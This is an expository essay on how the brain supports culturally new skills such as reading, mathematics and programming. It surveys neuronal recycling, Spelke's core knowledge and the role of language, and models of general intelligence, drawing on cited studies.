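Brain scans can show which parts of the brain people use for skills their ancestors never had, and reading is the best understood of these skills. Writing is too recent for humans to have evolved a mechanism for reading it, yet literate people everywhere recognize written words with nearly the same small region of the brain. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene calls this the *reading paradox*.

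The *visual word form area* is a region on the underside of the left hemisphere, towards the back, in a part of the cortex (the brain's folded outer layer) that people use to recognize objects. Dehaene (2013), in *Inside the Letterbox*, notes that readers of Japanese, Hebrew, English and Italian rely on very similar networks. The region responds to words rather than to their exact appearance, so seeing "RADIO" prepares it for "radio". In 2006 Raphaël Gaillard and his colleagues described an epilepsy patient who had lost tissue near this region in an operation. Before the operation, the patient read long words about as quickly as short ones, but afterwards each extra letter added to the reading time.

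"Nearly the same region" is true only at a certain scale. Most brain images average many people, but according to The Transmitter's *Mathematical brains*, sharper images of a single person's brain show the reading region as many tiny, scattered patches.

### Recycling as an answer to the paradox

Dehaene and Cohen (2007), in *Cultural Recycling of Cortical Maps*, proposed that reading takes over circuits that evolved for recognizing objects. In *neuronal recycling*, a cultural skill takes over brain circuits that evolved for a related function. A new skill needs a "neuronal niche", a set of circuits that can still change and whose old function is close enough to the new one.

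Brain circuits for recognizing objects seem well suited to reading because letters contain the same shapes, such as T, L and Y, that form where the edges of objects meet. These shapes help people see where one object ends and another begins. On this account, writing systems also changed over the centuries to suit their readers' brains. Mark Changizi and Shinsuke Shimojo found in 2005 that the characters of about a hundred writing systems average roughly three strokes each. The philosopher Charles Rathkopf reports in *Neural Reuse and the Nature of Evolutionary Constraints* that the reading researcher Max Coltheart doubts that scripts are as uniform as Dehaene suggests.

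The hypothesis makes three predictions:

- A cultural skill should occupy much the same place in everyone's brain, because everyone inherits the same older circuits.
- People should find a skill easier to learn the closer it is to the older function.
- The older function may suffer, because some of its tissue now does other work.

The location of reading in the brain fits the prediction, but it could be the same if people inherited no circuit for letter-like shapes. The visual word form area has strong connections to the brain's language areas even before children learn to read. Reading has to link sight to language, so it might settle there whatever the region did before. In *The emergence of the visual word form*, Dehaene-Lambertz, Monzalvo and Dehaene (2018) scanned ten six-year-olds six or seven times before and during their first year of school, so they could look back at what each child's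 reading region had done before the child could read. Rathkopf reports that the region had shown much less preference for any kind of picture than researchers had expected, and the 2018 paper explained its location by its connections. Reading seems to have developed in a region that was not yet fully committed to another skill.

Rathkopf also questions whether there was ever a paradox, because an ability can have a fixed place in the brain without having evolved. Even recognizing faces, the usual example of an evolved and localized ability, depends on experience. In 2017, Michael Arcaro and his colleagues reported raising three monkeys without letting them see a face. At 200 days old, the monkeys had no brain region that responded more to faces than to other objects.

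### What learning to read costs

Dehaene, Pegado and colleagues (2010), in *How Learning to Read Changes the Cortical Networks for Vision and Language*, looked for the predicted loss from learning to read in adults from Brazil and Portugal. Ten were illiterate, 22 had learned to read as adults and 31 had learned as children. They looked at writing, faces, houses, tools and chequered patterns during functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which detects changes in blood oxygen that accompany brain activity. In more literate people, the reading region responded more strongly to writing and less strongly to faces. But the loss was small, and literacy strengthened visual responses over a much wider area, including the first part of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes.

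Ten illiterate people are a small group, and people who never went to school differ from others in much besides reading. Falk Huettig's group in northern India tried to reduce the second problem by recruiting volunteers of the same social class from two villages, according to Nautilus' *Learning to Read in Your 30s Profoundly Transforms the Brain*. In 2019 Alexis Hervais-Adelman, Huettig and their colleagues reported on Indian adults who ranged from completely illiterate to highly literate. Literacy strengthened early visual areas' responses to pictures other than writing and made the brain's responses to text and faces more alike. It did not shrink the area that responded to things other than writing. The researchers concluded that reading recycles existing mechanisms without destructive competition.

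Brain activity is only indirect evidence that learning to read harms other abilities, since a weaker response to faces matters little if people still recognize them. *Does neuronal recycling result in destructive competition* describes behavioural tests of 97 literate, barely literate and illiterate people from the same socioeconomic background. Those who read better were also better at recognizing objects, even after the researchers adjusted for general cognitive ability and familiarity with tests. Reading may improve general visual skills, or people with better visual skills may learn to read more easily.

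*Reading instruction causes changes in category-selective visual cortex* reports a trial that avoids this uncertainty by assigning five-year-olds at random to lessons in either reading or spoken language. Before and after the lessons, the researchers measured the magnetic fields from the children's brain activity as they looked at text, faces and objects. The two kinds of lesson changed the children's visual responses in different ways, but there was no clear trade-off between words and the other categories. The children were at an early stage of learning, so a trade-off could still appear later.

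Evidence for a narrower side effect of learning to read has held up better. For most purposes, an object and its mirror image are the same thing, so a cup is still a cup when its handle points the other way. But readers of the Latin alphabet have to tell b from d, so reading conflicts directly with the older function. Felipe Pegado and his colleagues (2014) asked people to say whether two images were the same, ignoring left–right reversal. Literate people, including those who had learned to read as adults, had trouble with mirrored pairs, even when the images were pictures and not letters. Illiterate people did not have this trouble.

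Learning to read therefore seems to interfere with vision where the two need opposite habits, but it hasn't made anyone lose the ability to recognize faces or objects. *The impact of learning to read on visual processing*, a 2015 editorial, suggests much the same, citing a large study of children in which learning to read had no apparent effect on general tests of visual skill.

### From a sense of number to advanced mathematics

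Arithmetic has an older function to build on too. People can judge roughly how many things they see without counting, and many animals and newborn babies can as well. Psychologists call this ability the *approximate number sense*. Its accuracy depends on the ratio between two numbers, not on the difference between them. In a common model, the probability that someone picks the larger of two groups of dots is

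P = Φ( |a − b| / (w√(a² + b²)) )

where

- a and b are the numbers of dots.
- w measures how blurred the person's sense of number is.
- Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value.

With w set to 0.15, a plausible value for an adult, the model gives these results:

| Dots in each group | Chance of picking the larger group |
|---|---|
| 5 and 10 | 99.9% |
| 50 and 100 | 99.9% |
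| 90 and 100 | 69% |
| 99 and 100 | 52% |

People do barely better than guessing when they try to tell 99 dots from 100 without counting, yet a schoolchild knows for certain that 100 is one more than 99. The recycling hypothesis has to explain how people got from estimating quantities to knowing exact numbers.

The *intraparietal sulcus*, a groove near the top of the brain, towards the back, seems to link estimating numbers with doing arithmetic. Monkeys have neurons there that respond most to a particular number of dots and less to numbers further away. *Built to Adapt* (Hauptman, Liu and Bedny, 2024) reviews evidence that researchers can estimate how many things a person is looking at from activity in this area, and that the activity rises when people solve equations. Children who are better at estimating numbers tend to do better at mathematics later.

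In 2016 Marie Amalric and Dehaene tested whether this extends to professional mathematics. They scanned 15 mathematicians and 15 academics of equal standing in other fields while the participants judged whether spoken statements were true, false or meaningless. The statements covered algebra, analysis, topology, geometry and non-mathematical subjects. In the mathematicians, statements from all four branches of mathematics activated the same set of regions on both sides of the brain, including the intraparietal sulcus. These regions lay largely outside the language areas and overlapped with those that respond to numbers and formulas in non-mathematicians. The mathematicians also had weaker responses to faces near the regions that respond to formulas, so the loss that reading researchers looked for may appear in people who have practised mathematics for decades.

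Amalric and Dehaene concluded that advanced mathematics grows out of the same non-verbal circuits as the number sense. But the intraparietal sulcus, which is part of those circuits, also belongs to the multiple-demand network, the frontal and parietal regions that become active during many kinds of difficult task. Mathematicians may use it because mathematics is hard. In 2019 Amalric and Dehaene showed that mathematical statements activated the same regions whether easy or difficult. This makes effort an unlikely explanation, but it does not rule out a general ability to manipulate abstract ideas, which people might use for an easy theorem as well as a difficult one.

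Hauptman and her colleagues doubt that recycled number sense fully explains arithmetic. They cite studies in which the intraparietal sulcus responded no more to estimating numbers than to tasks that had nothing to do with quantity. Computer programs trained to tell from brain activity how many dots someone is looking at also failed when the person looked at digits instead. Children have a sense of number from birth but take years to learn what exact number words mean. We would expect them to learn faster if the words only labeled quantities they already had in mind.

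The philosopher Max Jones argued in *Numerals and Neural Reuse* that written numerals are a problem for the recycling theory. He drew on symbolic estrangement, the finding that people are worse at comparing a numeral with a group of dots than at comparing two numerals or two groups of dots. If "8" were just a sign for the feeling of about eight things, the mixed comparison should be easy. Jones also thought that numerals would require the old number sense to play two roles at once, whereas in recycling a circuit gives up some of one job to do another. He suggested that the theory of neural reuse might explain numerals better.

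### What programmers use to read code

Programming is an even harder case for recycling because it has no obvious older function. Code looks like language, so the language areas are a natural guess. In Python, the line

[x for x in "abcde" if x in "abracadabra"]

goes through the letters of "abcde" and keeps those that also occur in "abracadabra", which gives a, b, c and d. It uses English words and has a grammar.

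Anna Ivanova and her colleagues tested this guess in *Comprehension of computer code relies primarily on domain-general executive brain regions* (2020). They scanned people solving problems in Python or in ScratchJr, a children's language that uses pictures instead of text, and compared these problems with sentences describing the same content. Both kinds of code strongly activated the multiple-demand network on both sides of the brain. The language areas responded strongly to the sentences but weakly or not at all to the code.

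Liu, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Computer code comprehension shares neural resources with formal logical inference*, scanned programmers with an average of 11 years' experience. These programmers used a frontal and parietal network too, mainly on the left side, and its activity differed between "for" loops, which repeat a step, and "if" statements, which make a step conditional. They also judged whether pairs of logical statements were equivalent, for example that X and Y together rule out Z, and that Z rules out having both X and Y. Hauptman and her colleagues report that the programmers' responses to code overlapped with their responses to logic but not to language.

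Studies of expert programmers cannot show whether programming took over these circuits or built up new ones there. Liu, Colin Wilson and Marina Bedny scanned 22 college students before and after their first course in Python. Before the course, plain English descriptions of procedures activated the students' reasoning network, and its activity already distinguished loops from conditionals. After the course, code for the same procedures activated that network too. The students had learned a new notation for kinds of procedure that their brains could already represent. Monkeys may have a forerunner of this ability, since some of their prefrontal neurons encode rules such as "if this cue appears, choose the matching picture".

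That is recycling in a much looser sense than in reading. If the old function is following rules about anything, it is domain-general, and almost any formal skill will be close to it. Programming is therefore some of the best evidence that people use a general reasoning capacity for subjects their ancestors never met.

### Reuse and flexible specialization

The cognitive scientist Michael Anderson's theory of *neural reuse* holds that each small brain area contributes to many unrelated tasks, and that what it does at a given moment depends on which other areas it is working with. Recycling changes a circuit's job over months or years, whereas reuse can happen within minutes. In 2013 Anderson and his colleagues analysed more than 2,000 brain-imaging experiments and found that even small areas were active in tasks from several domains.

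An important weakness of this finding is that averaging the brains of many people can make neighbouring specialized areas look like one general area, because their exact positions differ from person to person. Hauptman and her colleagues point out that studies of individuals find areas that respond very selectively to language, faces or other people's thoughts. They agree with Anderson that the same tissue can do very different jobs, but think its job mostly varies between people with different lives, rather than constantly switching within one person.

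Their own theory, *flexible specialization*, is that people inherit some specialized systems, such as the one for language, a general reasoning system, and richly interconnected cortex that can take on a wide range of functions in early life. The most striking evidence comes from people born blind. Parts of their visual cortex respond to braille, to the grammar of spoken sentences and to mathematics, and the response to mathematics grows as the problems get harder. The visual cortex appears to contribute to some of these abilities, since disrupting it with magnetic pulses makes blind people misread braille and make mistakes when coming up with verbs. Amalric, Dehaene and a colleague scanned three blind mathematicians and found activity in the usual network for mathematics and also in the visual cortex.

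Seeing and grammar are not closely related, so if visual cortex can process grammar, a new function need not resemble the old one in content, contrary to what Dehaene and Cohen thought. Hauptman and her colleagues attribute the change to connections between brain regions. In sighted people, frontal and parietal regions send signals to visual areas that help predict what the person will see. In people born blind, the same pathways seem to carry information about language and reasoning.

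Tamar Makin and John Krakauer (2023) argue that many apparent cases of brain reorganization only strengthen abilities that the tissue already had. They and the researchers who see reorganization in these cases agree that existing connections limit what can change, so the dispute is partly about what counts as a new function. Age also limits reorganization. The visual cortex changes far less in people who lose their sight as adults than in people born blind, and most people learn algebra and programming long after the period when it changes most. The changes seen in people born blind are therefore a poor guide to how much a student's visual cortex can change.

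### How far recycled circuits can reach

Dehaene thinks inherited brain circuits make new skills possible but also limit which ones people can learn. In *Dehaene's First Law*, a short statement for the website Edge, he says that the difficulty of learning a skill depends directly on the distance between a circuit's old function and its new one. Some evidence fits this. Huettig was surprised by how quickly his Indian volunteers learned to read in their thirties, and thought adults found this much easier than learning a new language. But the law will remain hard to test until someone can measure that distance without relying on how difficult people find the new skill.

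Rathkopf thinks that reusing brain areas has widened human abilities more than it has limited them. If areas can work together in different combinations, 100 areas could form about 75 million different groups of five. Monkeys also seem to reuse brain areas, so this flexibility is probably older than the human species. Rathkopf infers that natural selection had little chance to tailor most areas to one kind of content, so what they can learn need not be limited by what our ancestors thought about. The number of combinations is a weak argument by itself, though, because most of them may do nothing useful, and it doesn't explain how a learner's brain finds a good one.

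The clearest limits are on the form in which people can take in information. Rathkopf notes that no script uses symbols with a thousand overlapping parts, presumably because readers could not tell them apart. People can often get around such limits by changing the form. Louis Braille designed characters from up to six raised dots, and some blind people can read more than 300 words a minute by touch. Limits on subject matter are harder to find. Nobody has identified a branch of mathematics that people cannot learn because it doesn't fit any older circuit. But the same poor fit that would keep people from learning such a branch might also have kept them from inventing it.

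## Early core knowledge and the role of language in combining it

Within months of birth, babies expect objects to be solid and to go on existing out of sight, and they expect people to reach for things by an efficient route. In *Précis of What Babies Know*, a summary of her 2022 book, the developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke (2024) calls the inherited systems behind these expectations *core knowledge*. She thinks each system is narrow and shared with other animals, so the systems alone cannot explain why only humans do algebra. She credits language, which lets people combine what the separate systems represent.

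### Six core systems

Spelke proposes that babies have core knowledge of six kinds of thing:

- Objects, which hold together, move along continuous paths and do not pass through one another.
- Places, which lie at certain distances and in certain directions from each other.
- Number, meaning roughly how many things are in a group.
- Forms, the shapes that distinguish one kind of thing from another, such as one plant from another.
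- Agents, which move by themselves and act efficiently to reach their goals.
- Social beings, who share attention and emotion and form lasting bonds.

The list of core systems has changed over the years. Kinzler and Spelke (2007), in *Core systems in human cognition*, named four systems and a possible fifth. A journal published 25 commentaries on the 2022 book, and several commentators asked for more systems, including one for substances such as sand. As with modules, the systems are hard to count without a rule for where one domain ends and the next begins.

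The proposed systems resemble Fodor's modules in some ways. They work automatically and unconsciously, and a person's beliefs do not change them. They also continue to work in adults, whose explicit beliefs add to these early systems without replacing them.

### What a long look can show

Babies cannot say what they expect, so psychologists measure how long they look at things. The evidence is best for objects. In one experiment that Spelke ran with Philip Kellman, four-month-old babies went through these steps:

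1. A baby watched a rod move back and forth behind a block that hid its middle, until she had largely lost interest.
2. The experimenters took away the block and showed her one complete rod and, on other trials, two short rods with a gap between them.
3. She looked longer at the two short rods.

Babies tend to look longer at what is new to them. The two short rods were more like what the babies had seen, so their interest in them suggests that they had taken the visible ends to be parts of one object. When the rod stood still behind the block, babies looked equally long at both displays. They seem to have relied on the ends moving together, whereas adults also use the ends' alignment.

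Fei Xu and Susan Carey found another limit. They showed ten-month-olds a toy duck and a child's shoe that came out from behind a screen in turn, never together. When the researchers removed the screen, the babies were no more surprised to see one object than two, although they had noticed that the duck and the shoe were different.

Looking times are easy to over-interpret, because babies sometimes prefer what is familiar. Spelke (2000) also cites an experiment by Karen Wynn, in which five-month-olds saw a doll on a stage, a screen come up to hide it, and a hand put a second doll behind the screen. When the screen dropped, the babies looked longer at one doll than at two, as if they had expected two. In 2002 Leslie Cohen and Kathryn Marks argued that the babies could have looked longer at one doll because they had already seen one on the stage, even if they had no expectation about the number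 of dolls.

Some findings have also failed to replicate. Spelke grants that this happens with babies' expectations of continuous motion when experimenters use videos instead of real objects. She suggests that editing breaks the continuity, and that babies are used to seeing people appear and vanish on video calls. These explanations may be right, but she offers them after the fact. Her better defence is that studies of babies' reaching support core knowledge of objects as well as studies of their looking do, and so do experiments with newly hatched chicks whose visual experience researchers had controlled.

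### Words that join separate systems

The core systems do not easily work together. According to Spelke, young babies see a movement either as an action aimed at an object or as a social gesture, but not both. They therefore do not understand giving, which requires thinking about a person and an object at once.

A natural language has words for things in every domain, and its grammar combines those words without regard to domain. A speaker who can say "left of the door" and "the blue wall" can also say "left of the blue wall", which joins a direction with a colour. If people can have the thoughts that such phrases express, learning a language could give them thoughts that no core system could produce alone.

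Some evidence comes from a version of the duck and shoe experiment that added speech. If an adult said "Look, a truck" for one object and "Look, a duck" for the other, babies of about nine months expected two objects behind the screen. If the adult said "Look, a toy" both times, they did not. The different names helped babies overcome a limit of the object system. But the names may simply have made babies pay attention to a difference they had already noticed.

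### Finding a hidden toy after losing one's bearings

The best-known evidence that language combines separate systems comes from experiments on *reorientation*, which is how people and animals work out where they are after getting lost. Suppose an experimenter hides a toy in a corner of a rectangular white room, with a long wall to its left and a short wall to its right. The diagonally opposite corner has the same arrangement, so a disoriented person cannot tell the two apart. Now suppose the short wall beside the toy is blue. The shape of the room still narrows the search only to two corners, and so does the colour, because the blue wall has a corner at each end. Only someone who uses both can find the toy without guessing.

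In 1986 Ken Cheng reported that disoriented rats searched for food about equally in the correct corner and the diagonally opposite one, although the walls differed in brightness and the corners in smell. Linda Hermer and Spelke tested toddlers aged 18 to 24 months after their parents had covered their eyes and turned them around. The toddlers also searched both corners, ignoring a blue wall that distinguished them. Adults went straight to the correct corner.

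Hermer-Vazquez, Spelke and Katsnelson (1999), in *Sources of Flexibility in Human Cognition*, report that children began to succeed at about six, when many of them started using the words "left" and "right". Among five- to seven-year-olds, success was associated with producing phrases such as "left of the orange one", but not with age, vocabulary or nonverbal IQ.

To test whether language caused the improvement, Hermer-Vazquez and her colleagues tried to keep adults from using language while they searched. Sixteen students repeated newspaper articles aloud as they heard them on a recording. While doing this, they watched an experimenter hide some keys, turned around at least ten times with their eyes closed, and pointed to where they thought the keys were. Like the toddlers, they used the shape of the room but not the blue wall. When the same students had nothing to repeat, they used both.

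In another experiment, other students who clapped back a changing rhythm mostly chose the correct corner. Twelve more students repeated speech but only had to remember which wall an object was behind. They did well, so repeating speech had not stopped people noticing the colour. Hermer-Vazquez and colleagues concluded that adults need language to combine shape and colour.

That conclusion depends on the rhythm being as demanding as the speech. To check this, the researchers had 15 other students each do one of three repeating tasks while searching for letters on a screen. They found no significant difference, but with only five students per task they could easily have missed one.

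### Bigger rooms, fish and place cells

Later researchers could not reliably reproduce the effect of repeating speech. Hupbach, Hardt and colleagues (*Spatial reorientation*) and Kristin Ratliff and Nora Newcombe (*Is language necessary for human spatial reorientation*, 2008) found weaker effects or none that were statistically significant. Both groups also found that spatial tasks could interfere with people's searches. *Dual-Task Interference in Spatial Reorientation* reports that repeating speech disrupted adults only when the instructions were unclear and there were visual distractions. Nonsense syllables had a similar effect, so the disruption probably did not come from the meaning of the speech.

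Children used coloured walls much more readily in a room four times as large as the 1.2 by 1.8 metre room in the original toddler study. Adults also rely more on landmarks in large rooms and more on shape in small ones. If language explained the difference between toddlers and adults, a bigger room should not have helped children who could not yet say "left of the blue wall". In *Two Fields Are Better Than One*, Twyman, Nardi and Newcombe review such findings across species and present the evidence against a separate module for geometry.

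In 2002 Valeria Sovrano, Angelo Bisazza and Giorgio Vallortigara reported that fish, which have no language, learned to find the correct corner of a rectangular tank with one blue wall. The fish might use two systems in turn, first approaching the blue wall and then choosing an end by the tank's shape, without combining the two in one thought. But human adults could do the same, in which case their success would not show that language had combined the two systems.

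The philosopher Duval (2024), in *In defense of language-independent flexibility*, argues that rodents have a system that combines shape and colour and guides their search without language. The evidence comes from *place cells*, neurons that each fire when the animal is in a particular spot. After researchers disoriented the animals, the locations where these cells fired usually lined up with the shape of the enclosure. They could also line up with a coloured card on the wall, if the animal had already spent time in the enclosure and the card had stayed put. In one study of mice, place cell activity also predicted which corner a mouse would search a few seconds later.

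In her book, Spelke replies that such a card may look as if it sticks out from the wall, which would make it part of the room's shape. In other experiments that support the general idea, children treated a square room as slightly rectangular when the pattern of dots on its walls created an illusion of depth. Duval answers that rodents use the shape of a room without first learning that the walls stay put, so if they saw the card as part of the shape, its stability should not matter either. This is a good answer, but the mice whose searches were predictable still went to the wrong corner about half the time despite a landmark, so an animal may be able to combine two kinds of information but often not do so.

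### What is left of the language account

The reorientation experiments were central to the philosopher Peter Carruthers's case that language joins separate systems, but he had given up the argument by 2012. The remaining evidence for Spelke's account concerns people who learned little spatial language. In Nicaragua, younger deaf signers had more consistent signs for left and right than the first generation, and did better on reorientation tests. A 13-year-old deaf child with very little exposure to language since infancy could navigate by shape or by landmarks, but did very poorly when he had to combine them.

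These cases suggest that learning spatial language helps. This is a weaker claim than saying that adults use a sentence each time they look for their keys, and it is easier to reconcile with the evidence that some people can still reason after losing most of their language.

The commentary *More than language is needed to represent and combine different core knowledge* (Krøjgaard, Sonne and Kingo, 2024) questioned whether language is the medium that combines core systems. Spelke agreed that people need other mechanisms too, such as a way to simulate events and keep the simulations separate from reality. She cited rats, which can apparently consider alternatives without words. When they pause at a blocked path, their place cells fire in sequences that match possible routes to the goal.

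She also proposes that language helps children choose among concepts. A mind that can combine concepts freely has far too many combinations to choose from, a problem she calls "the curse of a compositional mind". Speakers solve much of this problem for a child by talking mostly about what is useful, and languages tend to give short words to common ideas, as when "computer" replaced "computing machinery". On this view, children learn from their language a selection of concepts that earlier generations found worth having. This proposal doesn't require words to make the combinations possible, so it would not be refuted even if every reorientation experiment went against her.

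### Exact numbers and people who don't count

People have two core systems for number. The object system lets them keep track of up to about three things exactly, and the approximate number sense lets them estimate the size of larger groups. Spelke (2011) argues in *Natural Number and Natural Geometry* that these two systems contain the main information in the positive whole numbers. However, neither system gives people the idea of exactly seven.

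In 2004 two research groups published studies of Amazonian peoples with few number words. Peter Gordon gave Pirahã adults tasks such as laying out as many batteries as there were objects in front of them. They did well with two or three and worse with larger numbers. Pierre Pica and his colleagues tested speakers of Mundurukú, who have words for numbers up to about five but also use the word for five for somewhat larger groups. The Mundurukú were about as good as French adults at comparing groups of up to 80 dots. But they had trouble saying how many dots remained in a can after six went in and four came out, although the answer was only two.

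Michael Frank and his colleagues reported in 2008 that the Pirahã had no word even for exactly one. Speakers used the supposed word for "one" for groups as large as six when the researchers started with ten objects and took them away one at a time. The Pirahã could still match large groups exactly when both groups were in view, but they made mistakes when they had to remember the group they were matching. English speakers made similar mistakes when they had to repeat speech during the task. Frank concluded that number words are a technology for remembering exact quantities. In 2012 Caleb Everett and Keren Madora reported that people in another Pirahã village made mistakes even with both groups in view. They suggested that the people Frank tested had benefited from earlier lessons with number words.

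Pirahã life differs from French life in many ways besides vocabulary, so these comparisons cannot isolate the effect of words. Deaf adults who grew up without a shared sign language and invented their own gestures provide a better test, because many of them live among people who count and use money. Spelke cites evidence that their grasp of exact numbers is limited too.

### Can a child learn a number she cannot think of?

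Susan Carey has the most developed account of how children acquire exact numbers. In *The Origin of Concepts* (2009) she calls the process *bootstrapping*, and it works roughly like this:

1. A child learns to recite "one, two, three, four" without knowing what the words mean.
2. She learns that "one" goes with a single thing and, over many months, that "two" and "three" go with groups of two and three, which she can keep track of with her object system.
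3. She notices that the next word in the list goes with a group that has one more thing in it.
4. She concludes that this holds all the way up the list, so "seven" means one more than "six".

The early stages match how children learn to count. Many two- and three-year-olds can recite to ten but hand over a random handful when someone asks for four. They learn what the first few number words mean one at a time. Then, often at about three and a half or four, they can suddenly count out any number they can recite.

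Fodor argued for decades that nobody can learn a concept this way. To guess that "seven" means seven, a child must already be able to think of seven, so she has only learned a word. Lance Rips, Jennifer Asmuth and Amber Bloomfield argued more specifically in 2006 that what the child knows about one, two and three also fits a system that repeats like the hours on a clock, where one comes after twelve. If she chooses the number line instead, something in her mind must already favour it.

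Carey can answer Fodor that the child doesn't need the concept of seven in advance, only "the next word", "one more" and the idea that a pattern holds for every case. With these, the child can describe seven before she can think of it in any other way. This is a good answer, but it makes the account depend on general logical ideas that neither number system contains. Carey accepts something like this. In her commentary on Spelke's book, she argued that humans need at least one innate system of language-like representations in addition to core knowledge.

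The clock objection is harder to answer, and step 4 may not happen all at once. In 2012 Kathryn Davidson, Kortney Eng and David Barner tested children who could already count out groups correctly. Many could not say whether adding one toy to a box brought the total to the next number in the list or the one after that. Children may learn the counting procedure years before they see what it implies about numbers they have never counted to.

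Fodor's objection also applies to the blue wall. To understand "left of the blue wall," a child must be able to think of something as both on the left and next to something blue. If she could not do this before she learned the phrase, it is unclear how she learned to do it from the phrase. If she could, language helped her express or remember a combination she could already make.

### How far recombination reaches

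If new thoughts come from recombining old concepts, people are limited only by their stock of concepts and the rules for combining them. Grammar doesn't limit the length of a phrase, so anyone who understands "the wall behind the house" can understand "the tree beside the wall behind the house", and so on, as far as memory allows. A small number of core systems could therefore support reasoning about subjects that our ancestors never met. Dehaene, by contrast, expects a skill to be harder to learn the further it is from a circuit's old function. That distance matters less if people can build a new idea from several systems.

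The phrase "a number that gives −121 when multiplied by itself" uses familiar words and ordinary grammar to describe something that no core system could represent, and Bombelli calculated with it. "The largest prime number" is just as easy to say, but no such number exists. Children can rely on adults to talk mostly about useful combinations, but Bombelli had no such help and had to find out by calculation whether his made sense.

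## General intelligence and the multiple-demand network

Students who can follow Bombelli's calculation also tend to know more words than their classmates, remember longer strings of digits and do better at puzzles made of shapes. The English psychologist Charles Spearman reported this kind of pattern among schoolchildren in 1904. Psychologists have since found that scores on almost any two mental tests correlate positively, even if the tests have little in common. Spearman attributed the pattern to a *general factor*, or *g*, that contributes to every score. According to *Do Executive Attentional Processes Uniquely or Commonly Explain Psychometric g*, he thought of it as a kind of mental energy. Massive modularity would be hard to defend if all these abilities had a single source, but the correlations do not establish that there is one.

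### The factor model

In its simplest form, the model treats each person's score on a test as the sum of two parts:

score = loading × g + remainder

The loading is a number, usually between 0 and 1, that measures how strongly the test reflects g. The remainder covers everything specific to that test, including luck on the day. Psychologists rescale the scores and g to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and they assume that the remainders are uncorrelated with g and with each other.

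Since only g connects the tests, the correlation between two of them is the product of their loadings. If a vocabulary test has a loading of 0.6 and a set of shape puzzles 0.7, the model predicts a correlation of 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. Squaring a test's loading gives the share of the differences between people's scores that g accounts for, which is 36% for vocabulary and 49% for the puzzles.

One correlation cannot test the model, because many other pairs of loadings multiply to 0.42, but the correlations among four tests can. Suppose tests A, B, C and D have loadings of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.5. The correlation of A with B times that of C with D is 0.42 × 0.40 = 0.168, and the correlation of A with C times that of B with D is 0.48 × 0.35, also 0.168. Under the model, these products are equal whatever the loadings are. In practice they often differ, because two vocabulary tests, for example, correlate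 more strongly than their loadings on g predict. Psychologists therefore added narrower factors, such as verbal and spatial ability, which correlate with each other, and put g above them. In people, g accounts for about 40% of the variation across a varied set of tests.

### Three ways to get 0.42

The general factor, g, describes how people differ, so it can't reveal what they have in common. If everyone had the same capacity for general reasoning, that capacity would contribute nothing to the differences in their scores, and g would vanish. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) point out in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* that g is a feature of a population and does not measure how general any one person is. They propose measuring that directly, by testing whether someone can solve nearly all problems up to a certain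 difficulty, whatever the subject.

A mind made only of specialized modules could also produce g. If harmful mutations or childhood illness impaired many modules at once in some people, those people would tend to score lower on all kinds of tests.

Another possibility is that different tests use some of the same mental processes. If two tests each depend equally on 50 independent processes and share 21 of them, their correlation will be 21/50, or 0.42, the same as in the factor model. Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway developed this idea into *process overlap theory*. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* explains that, in this theory, a test question typically requires several processes, some domain-general and some specific to a subject, but no single process is necessary for every question on every test. Many kinds of question require the domain-general processes, which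 include controlling attention and keeping information in mind.

Weaknesses in these domain-general processes are particularly damaging. A person who knows few words may work out a sentence from its grammar, but according to *In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory*, one domain-general process cannot make up for another. Someone who loses track of the problem half the time won't get more than half the answers, even with a perfect vocabulary. Although the theory includes domain-general processes, g is not one of them. Schmank, Goring, Kovacs and Conway (2019) conclude in *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS* that g is an index of many abilities, not a psychological attribute in its own right.

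Han van der Maas and his colleagues proposed in 2006 that abilities might begin unrelated and become correlated because they help each other grow. A child with a good memory learns words faster, and knowing more words helps her follow explanations in mathematics. With only two abilities, their levels eventually settle at

x₁ = K₁ + m x₂

x₂ = K₂ + m x₁

where K₁ and K₂ are the levels the abilities would reach without each other's help, and m is how much they help. Solving the equations gives x₁ = (K₁ + mK₂)/(1 − m²), so each ability ends up depending on both K₁ and K₂. If K₁ and K₂ are unrelated and vary equally between people, the correlation between the abilities is 2m/(1 + m²). With m = 0.22, this is 0.42 again.

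We therefore cannot tell from the correlation between two tests which explanation is right, but studies that follow people over time can help. In 2017 Rogier Kievit and his colleagues reported that, among nearly 800 people aged 14 to 25, those with better vocabularies later improved more at reasoning puzzles, and those who reasoned better gained more vocabulary. Van der Maas's theory predicts this finding. The finding does not rule out shared processes, which could operate alongside abilities that strengthen each other.

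### Cheater detection and g

When John Tooby was asked what he made of general intelligence, he answered, "To heck if I know!" The psychologist Scott Barry Kaufman recounts this in Scientific American's *Is General Intelligence Compatible with Evolutionary Psychology?*, where he also describes an experiment that combined the two fields. He and his colleagues gave people a g test and 70 problems like Wason's. Some had arbitrary rules, such as that diet soda must be in a purple container, and others concerned precautions or social exchange.

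People did much better on precautions and exchanges than on arbitrary rules, as Cosmides and Tooby would expect. But people with higher g were more accurate on all three kinds of problem, which contradicts Satoshi Kanazawa's proposal that g helps only with problems that are new in evolutionary terms. The result is weaker evidence that people use general reasoning to recognize cheats in daily life, since solving a written puzzle requires reading a story and keeping a rule in mind. An evolved mechanism could also make exchange problems easier for everyone while g affects who gets them right.

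### Looking for g in other animals

Researchers look for general intelligence in animals by testing whether individuals that do well on one task also do well on others, or whether some species do better than others on all tasks. Judith Burkart, Michèle Schubiger and Carel van Schaik reviewed both kinds of evidence in 2017. They judged that studies of rodents and primates were consistent with general intelligence, but that researchers still had to show that the statistical factor shared across tasks meant the same thing in animals as it seems to mean in people. They also suggested that animals have two kinds of module, those that develop automatically and those that an animal builds by practising a skill until it becomes automatic, much as people learn to read.

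In several studies of mice, a general factor accounted for 23–44% of the variation in task performance. Amici, Barney and colleagues (2012), in *A Modular Mind?*, object that nearly all the tasks were spatial, so the mice may have differed only in how well they found their way. Banerjee, Chabris and colleagues (2009), in *General Intelligence in Another Primate*, found evidence of a general factor in 22 cotton-top tamarins. Other researchers, however, found that a single factor was not enough to explain chimpanzees' results.

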